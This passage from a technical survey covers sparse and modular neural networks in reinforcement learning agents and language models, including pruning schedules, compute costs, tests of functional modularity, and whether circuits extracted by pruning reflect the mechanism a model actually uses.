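Setting 90% of a network's weights to zero doesn't usually make it run ten times as fast, because processors are designed to multiply whole blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. *RNM-TD3* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by keeping a fixed number of weights in every small group, such as two in every four, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit.

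The study trained agents for four simulated robots, with two hidden layers of 256 units and 11 runs per setting. Keeping half the weights in the best pattern gave returns 1% to 14% higher than a dense agent's, while keeping one in eight gave returns 14% to 72% lower. The row-wise pattern speeds up only the forward pass, so training time would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of weights. Each step in the environment takes 7 forward passes and 2.5 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a dense forward pass, and removing half the weights makes forward passes twice as fast, the total time per step falls from 12 units to 8.5, which makes training about 1.4 times as fast.

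### When to apply the pressure

Removing connections before an agent has learned its task can spoil the data it learns from. *RNM-TD3* describes this happening in a simulated humanoid whose network kept only one weight in eight. Random deletions can cut the knee sensors off from the leg motors. The agent then tries to balance with its arms and soon falls, so it learns from short, uninformative episodes. The remaining weights also grow very large, which pushes the outputs to their limits, and the agent repeats the same actions. When the program revised the connections every 15,000 steps, about 80% of runs collapsed early.

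Redrawing the network's connections at random whenever it got stuck eliminated these early collapses, but the final return was still only 28% of the dense agent's. Another method, which didn't require a fixed number of weights in each group, matched the dense agent at about the same sparsity, so the amount of sparsity was not the only problem.

A simple precaution is to let the agent learn before applying the penalty. Soligo and colleagues applied no penalty for the first 20% of training, then raised it steadily to full strength by 30%. They chose this schedule after comparing the return and modularity that several schedules produced. In Pong, they started the penalty 40% of the way through training. After pruning, they trained the agent further without the penalty, which improved return and didn't make the modules less isolated.

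Gradual pruning follows a similar plan. Obando-Ceron and colleagues started at 20% of training and stopped at 80%, with the share of removed weights given by

s = 0.95 · (1 − (1 − x)³),

where x runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period. Halfway through, s is already 0.83. The schedule thus removes weights quickly while there are many to spare and slows down as the network gets smaller.

They also reset the connections that had survived pruning to their original starting weights and trained the sparse network again. It did worse than both the pruned agent and the ordinary dense one. An agent may therefore need more connections to learn a policy than to carry it out. That is a reason to start with a dense network when the goal is a readable policy, since only the final network has to be sparse.

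It's less clear how often the connections should change. Small agents in *RNM-TD3* did better with occasional changes than with frequent ones. On one robot, revising the connections every 4,000 steps gave a return of 9,036, compared with 7,895 for every 10 steps. However, Ma and colleagues found that any such changes destabilised large actors.

### The costs side by side

The studies use different baselines, so the table shows each method's effect on performance and compute in its own setting and can't be used to rank the methods. The table includes supervised results because some methods have no comparable test on agents. A dash marks a missing figure.

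| Method | System and task | Network | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training and pruning, 80–90% zeros (Graesser and colleagues) | Agents: Atari, simulated robots | Standard for each task | 10 or more | Little loss on average |
| Gradual pruning, 95% zeros (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | Agents: 15 Atari games | 15 layers, widened | 5 | Scores about 50–60% above the standard dense network |
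| Random deletion before training (Ma and colleagues) | Agents: simulated dogs and humanoids | 109 million parameters | – | Up to 40% above an equally large dense network |
| One weight in eight kept (*RNM-TD3*) | Agents: four simulated robots | Two layers of 256 units | 11 | Return 14–72% lower |
| Length penalty (Soligo and colleagues) | Agents: three grid tasks | Two layers of 32 units | 10 | Return 0.8–12.5% lower, training 17% longer |
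| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | Agent: diamonds and ghosts | 273,000 parameters | – | Return about 0.2 below an agent trained on perfectly filtered data |
| Named concepts (Grupen) | Agents: multi-agent games | – | 10 | No loss at moderate concept weights, near-total loss at high ones in most games |
| Discrete codes (Pravetz) | Agents: small-board Go, Breakout | – | – | No loss in Go, random play in Breakout |
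| Clustering loss with pruning (Filan and colleagues) | Supervised: handwritten digits | Small, fully connected | 10 | Accuracy 89.6%, against 93.4% with pruning alone |
| Top-k, up to 99.9% zeros (Gao and colleagues) | Supervised: predicting Python code | Mostly 8 layers, 2,048 channels | – | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability |

Performance drops most when a limit removes something the task needs, such as the ball's direction in Breakout. A method's average performance loss is therefore a poor guide to its loss on a new task.

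### Large agents

The extra compute hardly matters for a policy as small as the grid agent's, but it may rule out weight sparsity for a large language model. Gao and colleagues estimate that both training and running a weight-sparse model take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. At that rate, a one-day training run would take between 100 days and nearly three years. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the agent must run its network repeatedly to generate its training data.

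Gao and colleagues think better software and fewer dead neurons would reduce the compute needed, but they don't expect irregularly sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the same mechanisms in stronger dense models. Another option is to train a sparse counterpart to a large model on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. Yan and colleagues' method, which converts a trained model into sparse pieces, also avoids most of the training compute, but so far only at moderate sparsity.

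Two papers from October 2026 test how much of a large agent can be removed by deleting whole units, which leaves a smaller dense network. *TAP* (2026) prunes language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters that were already trained with reinforcement learning on text-based household tasks and online shopping. One alternative it tested, pruning during reinforcement learning, kept at most 42% of the original success rate when 40% of the units in the neuron blocks were removed. When 60% were removed from the smaller model, *TAP*'s own recovery method kept 69% of the original success rate at shopping, while none of the alternatives kept more than about 9%.

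*SPAR* (2026) pruned a robot-control model from 3.37 billion to 1.44 billion parameters, retrained it with supervised learning and then used reinforcement learning. The smaller model succeeded in 92.3% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 96.5% afterwards, compared with 97.7% for the full model, and it ran 1.89 times as fast. Doing the supervised retraining first may explain part of this success, because a robot that already completes most of its tasks gets plenty of reward to learn from. But the models and tasks differ too much from *TAP*'s to be sure.

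These results suggest that many units in large agents are unnecessary, but a dense network with 1.44 billion parameters is still far too big to read connection by connection. Even the sparsest of the proof-writing language models mentioned earlier have tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gradient routing has been used on agents with up to eight billion parameters, but it leaves them dense.

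## Structure in the wiring and structure in the function

A network's wiring can divide its units into clear groups without each group having a separate function. The grid agent's modules, the clusters in Golechha and colleagues' image classifiers and the modules that added numbers modulo 59 were all clearly grouped in the wiring. But the classifier clusters specialised no more than arbitrary blocks of units, and the addition modules depended on one another. Only the grid agent's modules showed evidence of separate functions, and the agent's design guaranteed part of that evidence.

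### Definitions and tests

Structural modularity is a property of the weights alone, so researchers can measure it without running the network on any data. A network is structurally modular if its units divide into groups with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. To test for this, researchers find the best division they can, score it with a measure such as the n-cut, and compare the result with the scores of random networks.

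Functional modularity depends on what the groups do. Let d(A, a) be the performance lost on job a from disabling group A. Groups A and B are functional modules for jobs a and b if d(A, a) and d(B, b) are large while d(A, b) and d(B, a) are small. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Showing only that disabling A hurts job a and spares job b isn't enough, because job a may be harder. For example, if avoiding obstacles is harder than approaching the goal, disabling almost any units could hurt avoidance and spare approach. The losses should also differ from those caused by disabling random groups of the same size in the same layers.

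Modularity is cosmetic when a network's wiring divides into groups that don't match any division of function. This is hard to establish because researchers can only test for the functions they think of. For example, a group that looks useless for recognising trucks might detect wheels.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran part of the functional test on image classifiers that had not been trained to be modular. They clustered each network's units by their weights or by how their activity correlated, then split the clusters by layer. They disabled each resulting group and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The groups from the clustering were unusually important more often than chance would produce, but their average importance wasn't always higher than that of random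 groups. So a few groups probably mattered a great deal, while a typical group mattered about as much as a random one.

A group can be important and still have more than one job, so Hod and colleagues also measured coherence, meaning how consistently a group's units respond to the same features of an image. The clustered groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, except when the feature was the image's category. The wiring of an ordinary network therefore gives some information about function, though not necessarily about the functions a person would list first.

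### Comparing wiring with random wiring

The random networks chosen for comparison determine what a structural score can show. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* removed 90% of the weights from small image classifiers, divided each network's neurons into four groups, and compared the scores with those of several kinds of random network.

| Network | n-cut | Share of connection strength leaving a group |
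|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, before training | 2.3 to 2.45 | 58–61% |
| Trained on handwritten digits, then shuffled | 2.04 | 51% |
| Trained on handwritten digits | 2.00 | 50% |
| Trained on handwritten digits with dropout | 1.84 | 46% |

Most of the gain in modularity over the starting weights also appears in the shuffled networks, so that part comes from having few, uneven weights rather than from how training arranged them. Seven of the ten digit networks trained without dropout (switching off random units during training) were still more modular than all 320 of their shuffles. On small colour photographs converted to grey, only one in ten was, and five were less modular than all of their shuffles. The paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which is fair because about half of a group's connection strength leads out of it.

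A stricter comparison shuffles only the nonzero weights, which changes the connections' strengths but not their positions. The trained networks were also more modular than these partly shuffled networks, which were in turn more modular than the fully shuffled ones. Both which connections survived and how strong they were therefore contributed to the modularity.

None of these comparisons involves function, which matters because wiring can evidently be clearly modular even when the task isn't. In one experiment in the same paper, ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise, a task with no natural subtasks. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained without dropout on photographs of clothing, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Networks that failed to memorise the labels showed much less structure, which suggests that structure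 develops as a network learns, whatever it is learning.

Filan and colleagues found better evidence for a link between modular wiring and function. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits matched. In the other they were independent, and the network had to add them and give the last figure of the sum, so it could usefully process the halves separately. Networks trained on the second version were more modular relative to shuffled versions of themselves, though not in absolute terms. Some networks had a near-perfect n-cut, almost zero, only because a few small groups of neurons had become disconnected from everything else, so the researchers retrained them until the score reflected the bulk of the network.

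### Why a wiring penalty might produce only the look of order

This suggests an argument against the penalties in "Penalties that favour modules". Those penalties measure wiring, which is a proxy for the separate functions the engineer wants. Training lowers the penalty in whatever way reduces the agent's performance least, and that may not separate its functions. Tidy wiring after such training is therefore weak evidence of separate functions, and weaker than the same wiring would be if it had developed without a penalty.

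The length penalty and the clustering losses are proxies for functional structure. They depend only on weights and positions, and the example of the two chains showed that a wiring score can change while the computation stays the same. They can still be good proxies, and how good depends on what they penalize.

The claim that training finds the solution with the lowest penalty is also roughly right, although it actually finds a low-penalty solution near where it started, which may not be the lowest possible. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* explains why that solution is often tangled. For a task made of independent parts, a network can mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are far more ways to do this than to keep the parts separate. Some penalties don't discourage mixing at all. For example, suppose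 a layer has to pass on two signals, x and y. It can copy each one with a weight of 1, or it can send (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which the next layer then unmixes.

| Penalty | Copying the signals | Mixing them | Extra cost of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 | 2 | None |
| L1 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Logarithmic | 1.39 | 2.14 | 54% |

A sum-of-squares penalty is the same for both, while the logarithmic penalty that Soligo and colleagues used on the grid agent is lower for copying. The route with the lowest penalty can therefore be the one that keeps signals separate.

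Whether that route also separates functions depends partly on how the penalty treats duplicated work. Suppose two modules need the same result, which takes 20 connections of weight 1 to compute. One module can compute it and send it to the other over a single long connection, or both can compute it. Duplication gets a perfect score under a clustering loss that measures only the share of weight inside groups. But if short connections have length 0.5 and the long one 2.5, the length penalty is 12.5 for sharing and 20 for duplication. Such a clustering loss could therefore produce modules that do the same thing, though redundancy seemed to fall when Golechha and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-2.

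In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by starting from a function. They froze a trained network and learned an on/off switch for every weight, keeping on as few weights as possible while the network could still do one chosen job. They then inverted the switches to remove those weights and tested what the rest of the network could do.

In one experiment, networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. The two tasks shared few weights, even though a network could have learned addition once and used it for both. With the weights for the first pair removed, an ordinary feedforward network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. In a recurrent network the figures were 2% and 100%. By this ablation test the networks had good functional modules, which formed without any penalty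 for modularity. But both modules do addition, and they are separate mainly because their inputs and outputs are separate. When a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. The grid agent's modules fit this pattern, since their inputs and moves were already sorted by axis.

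One argument for wiring penalties is that hidden sharing between two groups requires connections. If training removes nearly every connection between them, they can exchange very little, and if it removes all of them, neither can affect what the other computes. This doesn't rule out both groups doing the same work from the same inputs, and it leaves open how few connections are few enough.

### Two modules and two digits

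Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measured this directly in small supervised networks, each with two recurrent modules of 25 units. In the basic version, each module sees an image of one handwritten digit and has its own outputs. The network has to choose one of the two digits, and the right choice depends on whether one is odd and the other even. The task is very easy to divide, because each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, whether the other digit is odd or even.

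The researchers fixed the share p of possible connections between the modules before training. Inside each module every unit connects to every other. For this layout the modularity score Q, the one that the Louvain method uses, works out as

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p).

With two equal modules, Q is the share of connections that lie inside the modules, 1/(1 + p), minus the share that random wiring would put there, which is one half. Q therefore can't exceed 0.5.

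| p | Connections each way between modules | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways after training. For probing, they trained a new classifier to name each digit from the activity of one module. For ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules, then blanked out one module and recorded which digit became harder to name. For correlation, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained. They rescaled each result so that chance is 0 and a perfect link is 1, then subtracted the module's score for one digit from its score for the other.

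Suppose a probe of the first module identifies that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other module's digit 60% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.56, and the module's specialisation is about 0.39. If the second module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is also about 0.39, out of a maximum of 1.

All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even at values of Q above 0.4, which researchers usually regard as very modular, and rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. At p = 0.1, the modules had hardly specialised, even though there were ten connections inside them for each one between them. Specialisation changes most between p = 0.1 and p = 0.01, where removing nine-tenths of the remaining links between modules raises Q only from 0.41 to 0.49.

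A likely reason is that a connection carries a number rather than a single bit. Telling ten digits apart takes about 3.3 bits, and one connection could carry that much in one step if the network were precise enough. Sixty-two connections can easily carry information about each module's input to the other. Even in the most modular networks that Filan and colleagues trained with their clustering penalty, nearly half of a group's connection strength led outside the group. That is clearly far from the range in which Béna and Goodman's modules specialised.

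Specialisation was lower when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then reveals the other, and higher when the modules' inputs came from different sets of letters. Smaller modules and fewer links also increased it. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised only once a single module was too small to recognise both. This is the duplication problem again, and the remedy was to limit the modules' capacity rather than to separate them. A penalty on all the weights limits capacity inside modules as well as between them, which is a reason to prefer it to a loss that only penalises links between groups.

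Specialisation also changed between time steps. With many links, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit hadn't appeared yet began to specialise in the other one. In an agent with memory, a module's function may therefore change during an episode.

The result is weaker evidence against wiring penalties than it first appears. Béna and Goodman placed the links themselves, whereas a penalty lets training keep the useful links and drop the rest, so the same number of links may correspond to a different degree of specialisation. All three measures also detect where information about the digits is, not whether the network uses it. A module might receive the other digit's identity along with its parity and ignore the identity. With separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied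 context, a division of labour that the measures count as a lack of specialisation. Still, the study shows that a high modularity score doesn't establish separate functions, even in a task that seems ideal for producing them.

### Modules that work as a drain

Even complete separation in the wiring does not show that a module has no effect on performance. In some of the spiking networks that Ramavarapu and colleagues trained, described in "Modules in policies trained to navigate small grids", the latent modules meant to hold internal state had no connections to the action modules. Removing these latent modules still lowered the return, because they had been absorbing part of the controller's output.

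They could do this because each unit has a fixed total output, which it divides among the units it connects to. If 60% of a controller unit's output goes to the latent modules, removing them multiplies what the action modules receive from that unit by 2.5. Across the different kinds of network, the action modules' share of the incoming signal rose from 8–49% to 57–80%. Where cutting the latent modules' connections to the action modules improved the return, by a median of up to 47, the latent modules had been passing on interference.

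The wiring diagram was correct, as was the claim that no signal passes from the latent modules to the action, but the designers were wrong about what the modules did. Whether to call such modules cosmetic depends on whether absorbing signal counts as a function. Absorbing signal affects the return but does not help explain how the agent balances the pole. Ramavarapu and colleagues note that they didn't train the latent modules to compute anything useful, and they left these modules out when they moved on to a stronger agent.

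Most policies don't have units with a fixed total output, but they often have other steps that link separate groups. For example, one step makes the grid agent's move probabilities add up to one. Some network designs also rescale all of a layer's activity together, which would have a similar effect inside the network.

### Penalties that did separate functions

Results from some recent supervised networks are more encouraging. In the paper on Poisson noise, the network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs, and it was trained to make each output a different random function of one input. With no noise, or with noise of constant size, the network mixed all four inputs. When the noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the wiring split into four channels.

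An ordinary penalty can replace the noise. For each connection, it multiplies the squared weight by the activity of the unit the connection comes from. A unit with activity 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 adds 2² × 3 = 12 to the penalty. Strong connections add little if the units they come from are mostly inactive, which favours units that respond to only one input. Unlike the length penalty, this one depends on the network's activity as well as its wiring.

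In this task, modular wiring implies modular function, because each output can depend only on its own input if the four channels don't connect, and each of the four functions needs its own channel. The penalty also produced modules when the researchers gave the network mixtures of the underlying inputs, which it unmixed at a suitable depth. This resembles the test suggested earlier for the grid agent, with x + y and x − y in place of x and y, and it suggests that a penalty can lead a network to a division that isn't explicit in the inputs. But the number of training examples required grew exponentially with the number of independent parts. In small networks, stronger noise produced clearer modules and larger errors.

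Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested function more directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units learned five calculations on pairs of seven-digit binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much each answer changed. For each calculation, they then kept only the quarter of each layer's weights that mattered most, excluding any with practically no effect.

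Without a penalty, these subnetworks were large and lost some accuracy on their own calculation. With a strong L1 penalty, they were much smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network, but did worse on the other calculations. A sum-of-squares penalty gave larger and less accurate subnetworks, as expected if it doesn't discourage mixing. Specialisation occurred mostly late in the network. On a scale where 1 means each weight matters for only one calculation, the last hidden block scored 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first block stayed fairly unspecialised.

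Some of this selectivity comes from the network's design. Each calculation has its own output units, so keeping only the weights that matter for addition removes most of the weights leading to the other calculations' outputs. The test that disabled the grid agent's vertical module had the same flaw. The scores for the hidden blocks are better evidence because all five calculations share those units.

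Shi and colleagues also combined subnetworks by feeding the output of the subnetwork for a + b into the subnetwork for ab, which produced a(a + b) without further training. At the stronger penalties, the combination did at least as well as the full network. This shows that each subnetwork still works when the rest of the network is removed. It is weaker evidence that the subnetworks are natural building blocks, because the researchers converted the intermediate result back into an ordinary input, so running the full network twice should have worked too.

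Training can also penalise shared function directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained with a penalty on information shared between two groups of units. One task required the network to hold two independent items in memory. Without the penalty, units responded to mixtures of the two items. With it, the groups took on different functions first, and their wiring separated later. If this order is typical, a wiring penalty applied very early may push groups apart before their functions differ. This would be another reason to delay the wiring penalty, as Soligo and colleagues did to protect the return. However, the engineer has to choose the two groups in advance, and groups that share no information may not suit an agent whose decisions depend on combining information from both.

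### Modules that single units don't show

A network can have functional modules even when its wiring is tangled. Suppose one unit carries x + y and another carries x − y. Disabling either unit damages both signals, so neither unit is dedicated to one signal. But increasing x raises the activity of both units, while increasing y raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the two units' average activity from each therefore erases x and leaves y intact. The two functions are separate, but each corresponds to a direction in activity space that involves both units.

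Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In each network they looked first for two sets of units, then for two sets of directions at right angles, and finally for two sets of directions at any angle within limits. They disabled each set and scored the double dissociation by subtracting any damage to the other task from the damage to the intended one.

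| Type of unit | Sets of units | Directions at right angles | Directions at other angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (output has no upper limit) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (output levels off at both ends) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has no modularity when measured by its units, and a more thorough search for the best sets of units raised its score only to 0.08. Its directions, however, show a clear double dissociation. The activation function, which engineers rarely choose with interpretability in mind, determined whether the modules were visible in single units.

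Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models, where content separated from style in images and grammar from meaning in text. In those models, they tested only whether each set of directions retrieved the right kind of match, not whether removing it disrupted one ability and spared the other. A search over directions is far more flexible than a search over units, and it uses labels for the two functions, so it could fit a division that the network doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers tested the recurrent networks on new trials and ran controls. Even so, the method can only confirm a division that someone has already proposed.

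The ordinary grid actor, trained without the wiring penalty, may already handle horizontal and vertical movement along separate directions. If so, the penalty mainly aligned those directions with units so that a person could see them. That would still be useful, since tracing connections is easier than searching for directions, but the modular policy would resemble the ordinary one more closely than their wiring suggests. Researchers could test how much of the separation the penalty created by running Saha and colleagues' search on the ordinary actor and comparing its double dissociation with the modular actor's.

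## Whether an extracted circuit is the mechanism in use

A flexible search for directions or circuits can fit structure that a network doesn't use. Sparse networks have fewer connections to search, but researchers can still misidentify which ones produce a given behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes the assumption behind most of this work, that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks. Even if that is true, the subnetwork a program extracts may not be the one the model uses.

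### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives ablating everything else, and necessary if ablating the circuit alone destroys the behaviour. Suppose two units in the grid agent's actor each detect an obstacle directly above, and either can stop the agent from moving up. A circuit that includes only one of them can be sufficient but isn't necessary, because the other unit can still stop the agent. The inputs for the obstacle's position are necessary but not sufficient, because with everything else ablated, nothing turns the coordinates into a move.

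A circuit that contains most of the network will usually pass both tests but explain very little, so researchers look for the smallest circuit that passes. The string-closing circuit and the others that Gao and colleagues extracted are small and pass both tests, helped by an adjustment to the model's output scores. Pruning often left the model's confidence badly calibrated, so the researchers refitted the scale and offset of those scores. They say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

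### What replaces a missing unit

Later layers still take an ablated unit's value as input, so the researcher has to choose one. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to 0 removes a constant that later layers may depend on, while setting it to its average of 5 changes almost nothing.

| Method | What replaces the unit's activity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Also removes constants that the network relies on |
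| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Can create combinations of activity that never occur |
| Resampling | Its activity on another input, chosen at random | Adds noise, so fewer circuits pass |
| Patching | Its activity on a paired input with a different right answer | Misses whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest error | Shows the circuit in the best light |

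The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Setting one attention head's output to zero reduced a particular feature's activity by 57%, but fixing the output at its average raised it by 7%. The head probably supplied a steady background signal rather than the information that the feature represents.

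Patching can miss part of a mechanism. In Gao and colleagues' variable-type task, both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so patching can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced the last method in the table and found smaller circuits with lower error than earlier methods did. This may be because the constant does less unintended damage, but lower error alone doesn't show that a circuit is more faithful.

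Published circuits from ordinary dense models have also done worse under closer testing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined three of them. The circuits for working out which person a sentence refers to and for completing a program's documentation looked much less faithful than their discoverers had reported. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The same two circuits failed to match the full model even on ordinary examples of their own tasks.

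Causal scrubbing is a stricter method. Swapping two values of a unit that are equivalent under the explanation should make no difference, and neither should setting a unit that is irrelevant under the explanation to any value it normally takes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because the unnatural combinations of activity it creates should harm performance far more often than they help.

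That argument works for a circuit chosen in advance, but a pruning program searches for combinations of nodes that help with the task. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of the resulting circuits may perform a task that the full network performs differently or not at all.

### Readable circuits that may be wrong

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found evidence that a circuit extracted from a sparse model may not be the mechanism the model uses. Drori trained two-layer language models on simple stories, mostly following Gao and colleagues' method, and partly replicated their main result. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models' circuits were smaller than a dense model's at the same error. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and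 by a narrower margin.

Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the model had to output "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No story continues this way, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The 30-node circuit can't explain how the model does the nonsense task, since the model doesn't do that task.

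Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, and the circuit works only because the remaining units respond to names and almost nothing else. Other nodes responded to different inputs in the circuit, including one that was active for male names in the full model but for female names in the circuit.

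The most direct test used sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These two rules give different answers if both people are male. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on that rule.

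Drori traced part of the problem to a step that rescales the network's activity to a standard size. Suppose the full network's activity has size 10, and the few nodes in a circuit contribute 0.5 towards the right answer. If pruning reduces the total size to 1, that contribution is ten times as large after rescaling as it was in the full network. A few nodes then seem sufficient when the full network needs many more. Fixing the scale at its value in the full network gave much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

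### Replies to the criticism

As of December 2026, Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply, though their paper had already said that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but would have needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. But a commenter on the post who had run similar experiments had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits.

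Another commenter suggested a better test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to ablate. Suppose the grid agent moves left when a score is positive, and three units contribute +5, −5 and +1 to that score. A circuit with only the third unit passes an ordinary test because the other two cancel out. But the adversary can ablate only the +5 unit, which brings the score to −4 and changes the move. The circuit passes only if it also includes the +5 unit, which keeps the score positive whether or not the adversary ablates the −5 unit. The commenter would make the adversary use one choice of nodes for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

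Drori cautions that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and reveal little about weight-sparse training itself. Two other results support this distinction. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted new mistakes by the unpruned model, which pruning can't have caused. The single-weight study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used Drori's story models but changed one weight at a time and left the rest of the network intact. It found many more explainable weights in the sparse model than in the dense one.

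### Why one behaviour can have several circuits

Drori's competing pronoun circuits gave the same answers on every sentence used to find them, so no test on such sentences could have distinguished them. Redundancy can also produce circuits that are indistinguishable in this way, since either of two duplicate units can complete a circuit. The ablation method matters too, because it determines which parts of the network a circuit can use as constants.

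Two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input. In an online discussion of models that stand in for harder-to-read ones, Lange described two models that multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Only examining a model's internals could show which method it uses. Matching outputs on unfamiliar inputs are therefore good evidence that an extracted circuit is the mechanism in use, but they don't prove it.

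A description can also be true at one level of detail and false at another. "The agent compares its position with the goal's" may be true of every retrained copy of the grid agent, even if different units do the comparison in each one.

### Circuits after reinforcement learning

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) examines these problems in weight-sparse language models after reinforcement learning. The models write one step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Unlike the grid agent, they don't act repeatedly in an environment.

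Each problem lists known facts and a goal to prove. In a simple problem, the facts might be p and q, and the goal "p and q". In a composed problem, the goal might be "(p and q) or r" when r is not a listed fact, so the model has to choose the left side and then combine p and q. There are four simple tasks and five composed ones. The names and irrelevant facts change from example to example, but the rules stay the same.

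The main models have eight layers and about 416 million parameters. They have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights set to zero, with three random starts at each level. After supervised training, the models trained with reinforcement learning on composed problems only, making eight attempts at each. With the narrowest range of problem formats, this raised average accuracy from 59% to 94% in the dense models and from 68% to 96% in those with 75% of their weights set to zero, so sparsity evidently didn't prevent the models from learning this task.

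Sheng and Fu also used two broader ranges of formats to compare three starting points for reinforcement learning: a model trained on simple problems and then gradually on all problems, one trained only on simple problems, and one trained only on composed problems. The table gives the results for the moderate range, then the wide one.

| Supervised training | Composed accuracy before reinforcement learning | Composed accuracy after | Share of the composed circuit not found in the simple circuits |
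|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, then all | 44%, 47% | 68%, 78% | 34%, 16% |
| Simple only | Not measured | 4%, 6% | 5%, 2% |
| Composed only | 36%, 40% | 51%, 58% | 2%, 3% |

Models trained only on simple problems probably solved too few composed ones to give reinforcement learning much to reward. The last column suggests the models with the largest gains had added components for composition. But only two cases support this, and the one with the larger gain had the smaller share.

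### How much the circuits overlap

Sheng and Fu compared circuits from the dense and 75%-sparse models after reinforcement learning. They sorted connections into groups by layer and type, listed the ten most important groups in each circuit, and measured overlap as the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share three groups, for example, have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. On problems that both models solved, the overlap averaged 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from lists drawn at random in proportion to the groups' scores. The overlap was above chance at the other levels of sparsity (at 50%, it was 0.33 against 0.19), so the circuits weren't entirely unrelated.

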